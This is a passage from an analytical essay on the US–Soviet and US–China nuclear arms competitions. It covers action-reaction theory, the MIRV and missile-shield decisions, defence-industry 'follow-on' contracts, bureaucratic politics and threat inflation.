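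In a comment printed with Wohlstetter's second article, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone replied that he had highlighted one underestimate and left out several overestimates. They agreed that Americans had generally been slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make major technical advances, such as the hydrogen bomb and Sputnik. But in the late 1960s and early 1970s, officials had expected the Soviet Union to have accurate missiles with multiple warheads years before it did. They had also expected a large Soviet missile shield, and Chinese intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s. Halperin and Stone argued that these overestimates, rather than the missile counts, had justified the American MIRV and missile shield. They added that the threat politicians hear about differs from the secret estimates, because officials can make a small danger look large by disclosing selectively. An essay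 in The New York Review of Books also argued that government experts usually overestimated the danger, and that pessimistic officials treated worst cases as probable.

Wohlstetter and his critics can both be right. He showed that Americans underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, while his critics gave good examples of Americans overestimating what Soviet technology would soon do. American programmes in the late 1960s responded mainly to the technology.

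His figures also create a problem for statistical tests. American planners did not expect the actual number of Soviet missiles, so a study that relates American budgets to that number may find no reaction even if the planners were responding carefully to what they believed at the time.

### A race in two directions

In his second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, Wohlstetter (1974) asked whether the United States had been racing at all. He measured US spending on strategic forces (long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them) in constant 1974 dollars. It was well over $19 billion in the peak years between 1956 and 1961. From 1961 it fell by an average of about 8 per cent a year, to $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet strategic spending rose steadily over the same period, roughly in line with the Soviet economy.

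The total explosive power of American strategic weapons had also fallen by 1972, from a peak two and a half times as high. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, but the average warhead became less than a quarter as powerful. Neither total explosive power nor the number of warheads is a good measure of destructiveness on its own, since a large bomb wastes much of its energy close to the target. Analysts therefore often raise each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two thirds, so that one eight-megaton bomb counts as 4 and eight one-megaton bombs count as 8. By this measure, American strategic forces were nearly twice as destructive in 1960 as in 1972.

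Wohlstetter's figures rule out an American spiral, but they don't rule out reaction. He thought it absurd to speak of a race "between parties moving in quite different directions", but Richardson's equations show that two states can move in opposite directions while reacting to each other by the same rule. Suppose the first state starts at 30 and the second at 5, and both react as in the first row of the table. The first state's arms initially fall at a rate of 17.5 (0.5 × 5 − 30 + 10), and the second state's rise at a rate of 20 (0.5 × 30 − 5 + 10).

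In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in nuclear missiles. It had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964–65, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 missiles in silos and another 656 on submarines. The growth of the Soviet arsenal over the next few years is what one would expect from a frightened state that was catching up.

The continued growth is harder to explain. With equal coefficients, the state that starts behind approaches its rival's level but never overtakes it, but the Soviet Union went on to deploy more missiles than the United States. Other causes must have contributed, perhaps an ambition for superiority, an arms industry that could not stop producing, or a response to other enemies and to American technology. Wohlstetter himself noted that Americans had repeatedly underestimated how many Soviet missiles and aircraft were meant for Europe.

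Wohlstetter's budget series is limited evidence that the United States stopped competing, because much of the saving came from replacing old weapons with better ones. The United States retired nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers and many other costly systems. Wohlstetter thought the new force was safer from attack and easier to control, and he did not claim that the United States had stopped competing.

### Reactions that do not look like reactions

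McNamara had spoken of potential actions as well as actual ones, and Americans did sometimes respond to Soviet weapons that never appeared. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled that at one time in the early 1960s the U.S. government expected about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones that were clearly meant to stop missiles. Meanwhile, the United States had put MIRVs on its missiles, partly to get through the defenses it expected.

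American planning papers show that MIRVs were a response to the prospect of a Soviet missile shield, which a chart of both sides' deployments would miss. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a plan for strategic forces in 1967–71, called for decoys and other penetration aids that the United States could deploy after detecting a Soviet shield but before facing it.

Nitze adds that the Soviet Union had tested one system against both aircraft and missiles, but concluded that it would not work against large numbers of American warheads and kept it for use against aircraft. If he is right, the Soviet shield was small partly because the Americans had reacted to the prospect of a large one, and the first forecast was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

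A reaction can also be hard to see because a state arms against weapons it expects its rival to deploy, before they appear. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that the Soviet Union was deploying hardened missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had forecast, though no faster than the "higher than expected" case behind the American programme. A government that has already armed against the higher number does not need to respond when the missiles are deployed.

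Fear of a rival explains the later history of the MIRV less well. Halperin and Stone write that in 1967 officials suspected that a second set of Soviet installations, the Tallinn system, was a missile shield, but that by about 1969 almost all intelligence analysts agreed that it was not. The shield around Moscow grew slowly, and no other city got one. The United States deployed its MIRVs anyway. The expected Soviet shield may well explain why Americans developed the weapon, but not why they still deployed it after most of the danger had gone. Caution, a new purpose or the interests of the services that wanted it might explain that decision.

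A reaction may also differ in kind from what provoked it. In his 1958 essay *Arms Races*, Huntington distinguished competition in quality from competition in numbers and thought the first much less dangerous. A government can answer a threat by shifting money to better weapons rather than by spending more. Even Wohlstetter, the leading critic of the arms-race idea, regarded one of the largest changes in the American arsenal, the shift from gravity bombs to missiles, as basically a response to the growth of Soviet air defences. This response doesn't appear as a reaction in the budget, because spending went down.

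A state may also react to a threat by doing nothing, and it may spend more on defence when it expects the threat to be smaller. McNamara rejected a large missile defence system because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States had spent heavily on defences against bombers, partly because the experts who recommended them did not expect to face intercontinental missiles before the late 1960s.

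Wohlstetter saw that "action-reaction" becomes a tautology if any response counts, including a cut. The theory can fit almost any record if its supporters can also choose how long a response may take and whether the threat was real or imagined. A better test is whether evidence from before a decision shows that it was a response to the other side. The MIRV passes this test reasonably well, because officials cited Soviet missile defenses as their reason while they were still developing the weapon. A claim that a Soviet missile of 1972 was a response to an American missile of 1962 needs the same kind of evidence from Moscow.

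### What the official histories found

In 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ordered a study with access to such evidence, at least on the American side. Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe wrote it with Alfred Goldberg, drawing on a large body of classified material, and finished in 1981. They rejected the claim that either superpower developed its forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other, and instead found "complex patterns of mutual influence."

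Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) quote this conclusion in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a monograph from the National Institute for Public Policy. The institute takes a side in this debate, and the monograph supports modernising US nuclear forces and rejects the view that doing so would start an arms race. It uses the Pentagon history as evidence against the action-reaction explanation, but the quoted passage rejects the rival explanations just as firmly. In it, May and his colleagues wrote that a close look at the events would also rule out any sweeping generalisation about "inexorable Soviet designs" or technological momentum.

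Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, summarise a classified study that the RAND Corporation completed in 1973. Its authors, Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe, found that the superpowers' interaction was episodic and sluggish, and that their responses varied too much for any general model to cover them. (Wolfe worked on both studies, so they are not wholly independent.)

John Hines and two co-authors drew on interviews with Soviet officials in a 1995 report to the Pentagon. They concluded that fear of American advances in technology influenced what Soviet engineers designed, but that the number of weapons built depended mainly on the defence industry's need for stable production. On this account, both explanations are partly right. The industry's needs would also explain why the Soviet Union kept building after it had caught up.

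Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter, put the case against reaction more bluntly in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If Brown was right, American restraint could not slow the Soviet programme. The United States could still have been reacting to the Soviet Union, and Trachtenberg and his co-authors describe American policy as an effort to preserve deterrence in the face of a massive Soviet build-up. This is the case in the third row of the table, where only one side reacts. That side would benefit from an agreement that limited the other, but would gain little by disarming first in the hope that the other followed.

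### China's build-up and the American response

The same argument has returned with China. For more than half a century China kept a small nuclear force while the United States and the Soviet Union had far larger ones. China is now expanding its force quickly, and American officials are considering whether to add to their own. Critics of an American increase fear a three-way arms race. Bruce Blair and two co-authors argued in 2018 that surplus American weapons give adversaries a motive and an excuse to keep unnecessarily large forces. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote this argument in order to dispute it.

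Costlow and colleagues, who work at the National Institute for Public Policy and two conservative think tanks, reply that the timing of China's expansion does not fit a reaction to American numbers. The American stockpile has shrunk by more than 80 per cent since the fall of the Berlin Wall. If China were reacting, it should have built up during the Cold War and relaxed afterwards. They think a change in what Xi Jinping requires of China's forces explains the expansion much better, and they conclude that American restraint has not produced Chinese restraint.

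This is strong evidence against the idea that China matches American warheads, but much weaker evidence against McNamara's version. A state that wants to be able to retaliate cares about how many of its weapons would survive an attack and get past a missile shield. A shield that can stop 50 warheads could block the entire retaliation of a country with 50 left, but only a twentieth of the retaliation of a country with 1,000 left. China could therefore ignore the size of the American stockpile and still worry about better American sensors, more accurate missiles and interceptors, even while the stockpile shrank.

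Money may also explain the delay. In Richardson's model a state's arms settle at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so if the drag *a* falls by half, they settle at twice the level even if the rival's arsenal and the state's own ambitions stay the same. China's economy has grown enormously since the Cold War, and it can now afford a force that it once could not easily pay for. This does not prove that China is reacting to the United States, but it does make the timing of the build-up only weak evidence that the cause is Xi's ambition rather than an old fear that China now has the money to act on.

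Costlow and his co-authors also wrote in 2023 that the Biden administration did not want to expand the missile defence of the American homeland, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield for the whole country. The order cannot have caused a Chinese build-up that was already under way. It could still test McNamara's claim if analysts can distinguish what China adds because of the shield from what it had already planned. That will be difficult without Chinese documents.

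The Russian case is also mixed. In 2023 Russia and the United States each deployed around 1,550 strategic warheads, but that was the limit under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. The equal numbers are therefore little evidence of either side's motives. Russia also had about 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons against about 200 American ones, a gap the United States had accepted for decades. Costlow and his co-authors count that as evidence against action and reaction, along with the American decision not to copy Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and intercontinental-range nuclear torpedo. But both weapons would avoid a shield designed to stop ballistic missiles. McNamara's theory implies that a state worried about such a shield would seek weapons like these, although an ambitious state might want them too.

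People who deny that rivals react to the United States usually still want the United States to react to its rivals. Costlow and his co-authors recommend that it prepare for China to seek more than parity, and they note an emerging view among American nuclear officials of both parties that American forces may have to grow in response. Their position is coherent if only one side reacts. But a Chinese planner could reason the same way about American forces, and would then see any American increase as proof that Chinese restraint had achieved nothing.

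## Do arms makers and military services drive weapons programmes?

A government that arms because it fears a rival still has to decide which weapons to buy and how many. The people who build, operate and vote for those weapons have their own interests in that decision, and they could push a country into programmes it would not otherwise choose.

### Routine, bargaining and shared interest

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis with three models. Model I treats the state as a single rational actor. In Model II, large organisations do what their standing procedures have prepared them to do. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, explains that no government could function without these procedures but that they distort its choices, because an organisation that has planned for one problem will offer the same plan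 for a different one.

In Model III, policy comes out of bargaining between officials who each defend their own agency's budget, autonomy and morale. Scholars sum this up in the slogan "where you stand depends upon where you sit". The officials need not be cynical. Allison thought career officials come to believe that the health of their organisation is vital to the country, according to Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*

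Firms, military services and legislators may also share an interest in the same weapon. In his 1961 farewell address, quoted in *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973), President Eisenhower called this alliance the military-industrial complex and warned against its unwarranted influence, "whether sought or unsought". The influence can be unsought because a company, an air force and a senator can all want the same bomber without conspiring.

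If routine drives weapons programmes, next year's weapon should closely resemble this year's. If bargaining drives them, the results should be compromises that nobody designed and that officials justify in conflicting ways. If shared interest drives them, contracts should continue after the danger has faded. If a government responds only to a rival, it should change its weapons when the rival changes, and its officials should agree about the reason.

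### A missile shield with two purposes

The army had wanted a missile shield since the 1950s. Eisenhower refused to let the army produce the first version, and Time reports that the White House and Robert McNamara then resisted the military and Congress through the Kennedy administration and into Johnson's. By the time McNamara drafted his memorandum for President Johnson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were again recommending a shield, which would cover the whole country lightly and 25 cities more heavily.

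In January 1967 Johnson asked Congress for money for a missile defence system but said he would put off construction while he sought arms talks with Moscow. In September McNamara argued in a speech that a defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, then ended by announcing a thin one, later named Sentinel, against China. Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of Morton Halperin's book on bureaucratic politics, reports that the Joint Chiefs and Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, called Sentinel the beginning of a large defence against the Soviet Union. McNamara continued to say it was for China, and the president said nothing. The chapter adds that the first construction looked just as it would have if the aim had been to protect cities from a large Soviet attack.

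Bargaining within the government explains the decision to build Sentinel better than the idea of a state acting as one mind. A unified state could have had good reasons for a missile shield, since the Soviet Union was building one and China had fired a nuclear-armed missile 400 miles. But it would not have described the same system in two incompatible ways, or built the version it had just called useless. The Joint Chiefs got a start on the system they wanted, and McNamara got a public commitment to keep it small. Sentinel's investment cost was supposed to be no more than $5 billion. A later Defense Department memorandum concedes that Sentinel was not necessary, but adds that it had strengthened the case for rejecting more expensive programmes.

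Bargaining doesn't explain the timing of the decision, because the services had already asked for a missile shield for about a decade without success. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* compares four explanations (national interest, bureaucratic politics, the military-industrial complex and domestic politics) and concludes that each president chose the purpose that suited his political needs. Johnson faced an election in 1968, and *Time* repeats a joke that Sentinel was a defence against Republicans. In March 1969 President Nixon, facing different domestic pressures, changed the shield's purpose to protecting American missiles. The National Security Archive notes that the United States eventually abandoned the shield, which the military-industrial explanation would not have predicted.

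### Who wanted multiple warheads?

Countering a Soviet missile shield was not the original reason for American multiple warheads (MIRVs), although planning papers justified them that way. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study that draws on Ted Greenwood's 1975 history of the weapon, quotes Senate testimony by John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, that planners in 1961–62 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. He said that splitting each missile's payload let them cover the targets with fewer missiles, and that they later realised the same idea would work against a shield. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, also said that funding had begun before Americans knew about Moscow's missile defence system. Both men testified in 1968–69, when fear of a large Soviet shield was fading and a justification that didn't depend on it was convenient. Still, the timing they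 described weakens the claim that the MIRV began as a reaction to Soviet defences.

The MIRV had civilian backers, so the services' greed alone does not explain it either. At first the Joint Chiefs preferred one large warhead per missile, and civilians such as Harold Brown reportedly had to persuade them otherwise. The MIRV also helped McNamara argue that a missile defence could never work, and it let him cover more targets while refusing the Air Force's requests for more missiles.

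Greenwood counted five groups that invented the MIRV at about the same time, and he rejected all explanations that relied on one cause, whether technology, bureaucracy or the choices of leaders. Morgan (2000), in *Factors promoting weapons research in cold war America*, thinks he overlooked the scientists, whose drive to innovate she considers the main cause. The physicist Herbert York went further and doubted that any decision could have stopped the weapon. But the Soviet Union used similar technology in the early 1960s to release a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite and did not build MIRVs at the time, so the technology was not enough without people who wanted the weapon.

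Allison returned to such questions with Frederic Morris in a 1975 article on what determines military weapons. Evangelista (1989), in *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, cites it as an example of how strongly the security literature emphasises bureaucratic politics. The MIRV's later history supports that emphasis. The United States kept the weapon even after a 1972 treaty limited missile defences. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, recalled that it "did not really consider giving them up".

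Many of the targets were Soviet weapons, so the need to cover more targets was not clearly a domestic cause. As the Soviet Union built more silos, American planners who wanted to destroy them needed more warheads. The rivalry therefore helps explain the demand for warheads, but not why planners wanted to destroy the silos when a secure ability to retaliate would have deterred an attack.

### A new contract as the old one ends

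The political scientist James Kurth offered the most specific version of the military-industrial explanation, in hearings that the Joint Committee on Defense Production published as *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). He identified nine major production lines for military aircraft, missiles and space systems. He argued that when a line was about to finish a large contract, the government gave it another, usually for a similar but more advanced product. He called this the follow-on imperative. Kurth (1984) added a "bail-out" imperative.

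| Production line | Contract that ended | Contract that began | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | B-58 bomber | F-111 fighter-bomber (development) | 1962 |
| Douglas | Nike Zeus anti-missile missile | Spartan anti-missile missile (development) | 1965 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile | Minuteman III (production) | 1968 |
| Lockheed Missiles and Space | Polaris missile | Poseidon missile (production) | 1968 |
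| Lockheed-Georgia | C-141 transport | C-5A transport (production) | 1968 |
| Rockwell | Apollo | Space shuttle (development) | 1972 |
| General Dynamics | F-111 | F-16 fighter (development) | 1974 |

Some of these matches would occur by chance. On the General Dynamics, Rockwell, Boeing and two Lockheed lines, Kurth lists 12 endings between 1960 and 1977. Seven fell in the same year that development or production of something else started on the same line. The five lines had 24 such starts over 18 years, or 90 line-years, so chance alone would produce about three matches. Kurth's looser claim, that the new contract usually comes within a year, is weaker evidence because about 70 per cent of all the years on those lines lie within a year of some start.

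A match can also arise because the new weapon ends production of the old one. A government that wants a better missile will stop buying Minuteman when Minuteman III is ready, even if it doesn't care about Boeing's workforce. The F-111 is better evidence that a manufacturer's needs mattered, because it wasn't just a new version of the B-58. Kurth says General Dynamics had lost so much on a commercial airliner that it needed the contract to avoid bankruptcy.

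Excess capacity makes this pressure plausible. Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official, said at the same hearings that the Defense Department regulated and financed its largest suppliers, judged their claims and was almost their only buyer. He said it had also made it hard for them to leave the business. Some companies, he wrote, expanded for each big contract and later asked the government what it would put into the new plant.

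Kurth also made predictions, which is rare in this literature. In 1977 four production lines were running out of work, at Boeing, Lockheed-Georgia, Vought and Rockwell. He expected enormous pressure to give Boeing either the MX missile or a cruise missile, and pressure to find a new role for Lockheed-Georgia's C-5A and to let Vought export its A-7. Boeing won the air-launched cruise missile in 1980, though only after a competition with General Dynamics. President Reagan revived Rockwell's B-1 bomber in 1981, and the Air Force ordered more C-5s in 1982. Vought never built another new combat aircraft of its own. Three of the four lines therefore got new work, but American military budgets rose so fast after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 that there was money for many programmes.

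Years when military budgets are tight are a better test. In April 2009 the Pentagon announced that it would end production of the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport and cancel a planned bomber. The Mitchell Institute (2009), which promotes air power, warned that by 2012 only one American production line would be building the most modern fighters. That was the F-35 line, which belonged to Lockheed. Lockheed also made the F-22, so it had a newer aircraft to move on to, but Boeing had nothing to follow the C-17 on its line.

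### Votes and local money

The F-22 also shows how far local jobs sway legislators. Its makers had suppliers in more than 40 states, and Senator Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the aircraft, led an effort to buy seven more for $1.75 billion. President Obama threatened a veto, and in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money. Fewer than 20 senators represented states without a supplier, so at least 38 of the 58 voted against work in their own states.

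Votes on nuclear weapons show the same pattern. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment against Nixon's missile shield. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony studied the Senate's votes on the shield from 1968 to 1970 and found that ideology explained them better than local economic benefit did. James Lindsay later reached a similar conclusion about congressional votes on strategic weapons.

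Local interests matter more for where the money goes than for whether a major weapon survives, though even this depends on how it is measured. *Spending vs Funding in Budget Research* re-examines a 2016 study by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler. Standard spending data show no link between a legislator's committee seat and military construction money for the district, but data on what Congress appropriated for construction show a strong one. A legislator who can get a barracks built in the home district may have much less influence over a bomber, which a president and the whole Senate are watching.

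### Soviet designers and their masters

The Soviet Union had organisations that depended on weapons programmes, even though it had no private shareholders or contested elections. Design bureaus, each under a chief designer, developed the missiles. The Military-Industrial Commission, under the Council of Ministers, coordinated the ministries that built them. Secrecy shielded all of these organisations from outside critics, as it later shielded the agency that made biological weapons.

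The similarity of the Soviet missiles suggests that the design bureaus had influence. A table reprinted in *The Origin of MIRV* lists two missiles that entered service in 1975, the SS-17 from Mikhail Yangel's bureau and the SS-19 from Vladimir Chelomei's. Both carried several warheads, sat in hardened silos, could lift about 8,000 pounds and had ranges of more than 5,000 nautical miles. The same two bureaus had each supplied a new missile in 1966. A government that cared only about the American threat would probably have chosen the better design, unless it wanted insurance against one failing. American duplication had similar causes. According to York, the Air Force wanted the air-launched Skybolt missile because the Navy already had Polaris.

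Evangelista takes a different view of how new kinds of weapons begin. Drawing on his 1988 book, *Innovation and the Arms Race*, he argues that American innovation comes from below and Soviet innovation from above. His main case is small battlefield nuclear weapons. The US Army did not initially ask for them, and the syllabus for a 1947–48 army staff college course on trends in warfare gives no sign that it covered nuclear support for ground troops. Scientists and a few officers promoted the idea and built support for it in the services and Congress. They gained their chance when the Korean War raised fears of a similar attack in Europe. The first systems reached Britain and the Mediterranean fleet secretly in 1952.

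In the Soviet Union, by contrast, designers and officers had little freedom to promote a new weapon on their own. Leaders stepped in after a foreign development alarmed them, then committed large resources to the new weapon. If this is right, the action-reaction explanation fits Soviet innovation better than American, and an American laboratory could start a competition that Soviet leaders joined out of fear.

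Evangelista's contrast is harder to apply to Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield in space, which looks like an order from above. *The Origin of MIRV* treats it as one, and notes that on the morning Reagan announced it, Pentagon officials testified that such technology was far off. Evangelista replies that weapons designers had pressed for it for years. By March 1982, a report for investors already described missile defence as a national priority and said its funding had risen 57 per cent in a year.

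The two accounts of the Soviet Union can be reconciled. Leaders may have decided when to enter a new field, while bureaus and factories affected how many designs the leaders approved and how long production ran. John Hines's interviews with Soviet officials support this, since they traced the number of weapons to the needs of industry.

### Do agencies really get their way?

Krasner objects that presidents choose most of the important players and set the rules. They appoint the heads of departments, decide whose advice to hear and can dismiss anyone who resists. During the Cuban missile crisis, John Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, even though Robert's post gave him no claim to a role, and overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site. Officials also often take positions that do not reflect their departments' interests. In 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued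 for diplomacy in Vietnam while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives.

Krasner also worries that if voters blame the bureaucracy for the Vietnam War, they have no reason to punish the presidents who fought it. He accepts that agencies sometimes prevail, but thinks they do so only when the president is not paying attention. Robert Art, another early critic, made a similar concession in 1973, writing that bureaucrats will probably get their way on "bread and butter issues" that interest neither the president nor the relevant members of Congress.

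In *Rethinking Allison Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond credit Allison with stating explanations that earlier scholars had left implicit, but find the logic of his models too loose to test. Model III, for example, does not make clear whether the bargaining officials are rational. It also includes so many influences that almost any outcome could fit it, and it neglects the fact that a president outranks the other players. Bendor and Hammond add that simple routines need not produce crude behaviour, because an organisation can combine them in sophisticated ways.

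Rhodes tested whether the US Navy's top officer, the Chief of Naval Operations, favours his own part of the service when buying weapons. Each chief comes from one of three rival communities, for aircraft, surface ships and submarines. Presidents have paid little attention to the mix of ships and aircraft, and Rhodes found no evidence in Johnson's presidential library that Johnson ever considered it. Krasner and Art would expect agencies to get their way on such an issue, so by their reasoning a chief who was a pilot would have bought more aircraft.

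Rhodes compared the aircraft share of the Navy's procurement budget from 1956 to 1988 under chiefs from the aviation, surface and submarine communities, allowing for wars and a long-term trend. The chief's background made no significant difference. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation. Aircraft took 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under him, compared with 35.5 per cent under the previous three chiefs and 31.6 per cent under his immediate predecessor. Rhodes also examined shipbuilding and the composition of the fleet, and found that chiefs from the submarine service did not build more submarines. He concludes that ideas about naval warfare, such as the belief in a great battle fleet, predict the Navy's choices better than officers' interests do.

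This is strong evidence against the view that the officer in charge favours his own branch, but weaker evidence against other domestic explanations. Zumwalt oversaw only a few budgets, so the test could miss a shift of two or three percentage points. We would also expect stable shares if the three communities had a lasting bargain, or if the Navy followed routine. It kept fifteen battleships throughout the 1930s, and in the 1980s it aimed to have fifteen aircraft carriers. Nor did Rhodes test whether shipyards and legislators keep the whole budget high. *Riding Waves or Making Waves?* (Lebovic 1994), which separates spending by service and type of weapon, did find that pressures from programmes affected weapons budgets between 1981 and 1993.

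### Fear sets the total, interests shape the list

Presidents and agencies may each prevail at different stages. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, find that presidents have most power when they set the agenda and choose between options, while bureaucratic politics better explains how the options are drawn up. An agency may therefore drop a weapon before the president can consider it. Garwin says the Air Force repeatedly cancelled the air-launched cruise missile because it threatened the case for the B-1 bomber.

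When the Cold War ended, the threat shrank and American defence budgets fell, as the security dilemma predicts. But *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Washington protected production lines and local jobs at the expense of research for future needs, whereas after earlier wars it had cut weapons and kept up research. Firms and legislators could not keep spending at its old level, but they could influence what the smaller budget bought. The American evidence therefore suggests that domestic politics explains which weapons a country buys, and to some extent how many, much better than it explains why the country competes at all.

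Yet the choice of weapon can make a rivalry worse, especially when a new missile can destroy the other side's silos. In November 1963 the Navy began to define a successor to Polaris that could get through to defended cities. A year later, after an Air Force contractor had proposed multiple warheads, Pentagon officials told the Navy to add them, along with guidance that might make the missile accurate enough to hit silos. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who found that only a few people in the programme fully understood how its mission might change. Soviet planners had reason to fear the result, whether or not anyone in Washington had considered how it would look to them.

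## Do officials and lobbies exaggerate foreign threats?

An agency that wants a new weapon needs a danger to justify it, and the agency often helps decide how great that danger is. Threat inflation, or making a foreign danger look greater than the evidence supports, doesn't require lying. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on New Hampshire's gentlest ski slopes about avalanches, using true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories mislead because the speaker doesn't mention how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

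An honest mistake is not inflation, and neither is prudent planning. A military planner may prepare for the worst plausible case, as McNamara did, provided that he tells people it is the worst case. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs that someone has gone beyond ordinary caution:

- The claims fall outside the range that disinterested experts would consider plausible.
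- The speaker assumes the worst on several questions that have little to do with each other.
- The speaker demands better evidence for reassuring intelligence than for alarming intelligence.
- The argument is circular, as when officials cite a ruler's hostile intentions as evidence that he has weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

The second sign can mislead. If honest errors are as likely to be too low as too high, an analyst who gets four unrelated questions wrong will overestimate the threat on all four only one time in 16. But a cautious planner will also assume the worst on all four, and differs from a threat inflator only in stating openly that these are worst-case assumptions.

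### When advisers and the public want different warnings

Suppose an adviser must decide whether to warn about a danger that has probability *p* of being real. Missing a real threat would ruin his career, a loss of 10, while a false alarm would be a loss of only 1. He should warn when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). For the public, a false alarm is worse relative to a missed threat, because the public pays for the weapons or the war. If its loss is 3 from a missed threat and 1 from a false alarm, it would want a warning only when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 25 per cent.

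Suppose there are 100 dangers, each with a 15 per cent chance of being real, so that on average 15 are real and 85 are false alarms. The adviser warns about all of them, because he loses 85 units from the false alarms but would lose 150 from missing the real threats. If the public acts on every warning, it also loses 85 units, but it would have lost only 45 by ignoring them all.

An adviser who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a threat is real could say so and let the public decide. The public would then do nothing, and he might still be blamed if the danger proved real. He therefore has a reason to overstate the probability or leave it out, even if he has no weapons to sell. An agency that loses nothing from false alarms serves its own interests best by warning about everything.

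Incentives can also keep advisers quiet. If the humiliation of a false alarm would be a loss of 5 to the adviser, his threshold for warning rises to a third, and he will not mention some dangers that the public wants to hear about.

### Why debate does not always correct the exaggeration

Kaufmann thinks the "marketplace of ideas", in which open debate exposes weak claims, often fails in foreign policy. In principle it should work, because voters pay for wars and opposition politicians want to show that the government is wrong. But only the White House can see all of the government's secret intelligence, so it can publish the alarming parts and withhold the doubts. It also has no competitor of similar standing on foreign policy, whereas Congress, the courts, unions and churches all have some authority on domestic policy.

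Reporters depend on officials too, especially when the opposition is quiet and there are no prominent critics to quote. Kaufmann cites a study of the 393 sources in two weeks of American network news stories about Iraq in early 2003. More than half were US officials, and only 4 per cent were Americans who expressed doubts about the policy.

Officials can also change the question under debate. Before 2002 Americans mostly discussed whether Saddam Hussein could attack his neighbours, and most experts thought the United States could contain him. The Bush administration asked whether he would attack the United States. Many supporters of containment had no settled answer to that, and the new question split the Democrats. Kaufmann compares this with the rise of the Republicans before the Civil War. Parties that favoured commerce had won only two of fifteen presidential elections until slavery replaced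 the economy as the main issue and divided their opponents.

The Cato Institute adds that learning about foreign weapons is expensive and brings most people no benefit, so most of the information comes from people with a stake in the issue. It expects exaggeration mainly where responding to a threat would bring large gains to a few people and small costs to everyone else. Competition between agencies can limit exaggeration, for example if the air force corrects the army's claims because it fears losing money to the army.

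Agencies and interest groups can also cooperate. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asks why industrial powers overextend themselves. He compares five cases, including Germany before the First World War and the United States during the Cold War, and emphasises logrolling, in which groups trade support for each other's projects. In Germany the navy and heavy industry wanted a fleet that alarmed Britain, while the great landowners wanted grain tariffs that hurt Russia.

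Suppose two groups each want a project that is worth 5 to that group and nothing to anyone else. Each project costs the country 8, of which each group pays 1 and everyone else pays 6. If the groups support each other's projects, each gains 3 (5 − 1 − 1) and everyone else loses 12.

A coalition like this can't easily tell voters that they are paying for a trade among its members, so it says that enemies surround the country. According to *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a post on Duck of Minerva, people then start to believe the story, leaders become trapped by their own rhetoric, and other countries hear it and line up against the country. Snyder expects democracies to abandon such myths sooner, because the voters harmed by them can remove the government.

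### Forecasts of Soviet power

American officials had a strong reason to sound alarmed in the late 1940s, because they needed money from Congress. According to a much-repeated story, Senator Arthur Vandenberg told President Truman in 1947 that he would have to frighten the country to get aid for Greece and Turkey. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, uses this advice to introduce a long tradition of overstating threats before major national efforts. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, includes early estimates of the Soviet threat with Vietnam and Iraq as cases of threat inflation.

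In NSC-68, a secret paper of April 1950, Paul Nitze and his colleagues called for a large military build-up. They warned that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. Dean Acheson later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", and admitted that he might have made his points "clearer than truth".

NSC-68's forecast of Soviet bombs was not wildly wrong, since later estimates put the 1954 stockpile at about 150. NSC-68 had less support for treating Soviet policy as a design for world domination. Truman did not approve its conclusions until September 1950, after North Korea had attacked the South. Western leaders saw that attack as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand, but Jervis reports that Stalin authorised it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. Western leaders could make this mistake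 without a lobby or a dishonest official misleading them.

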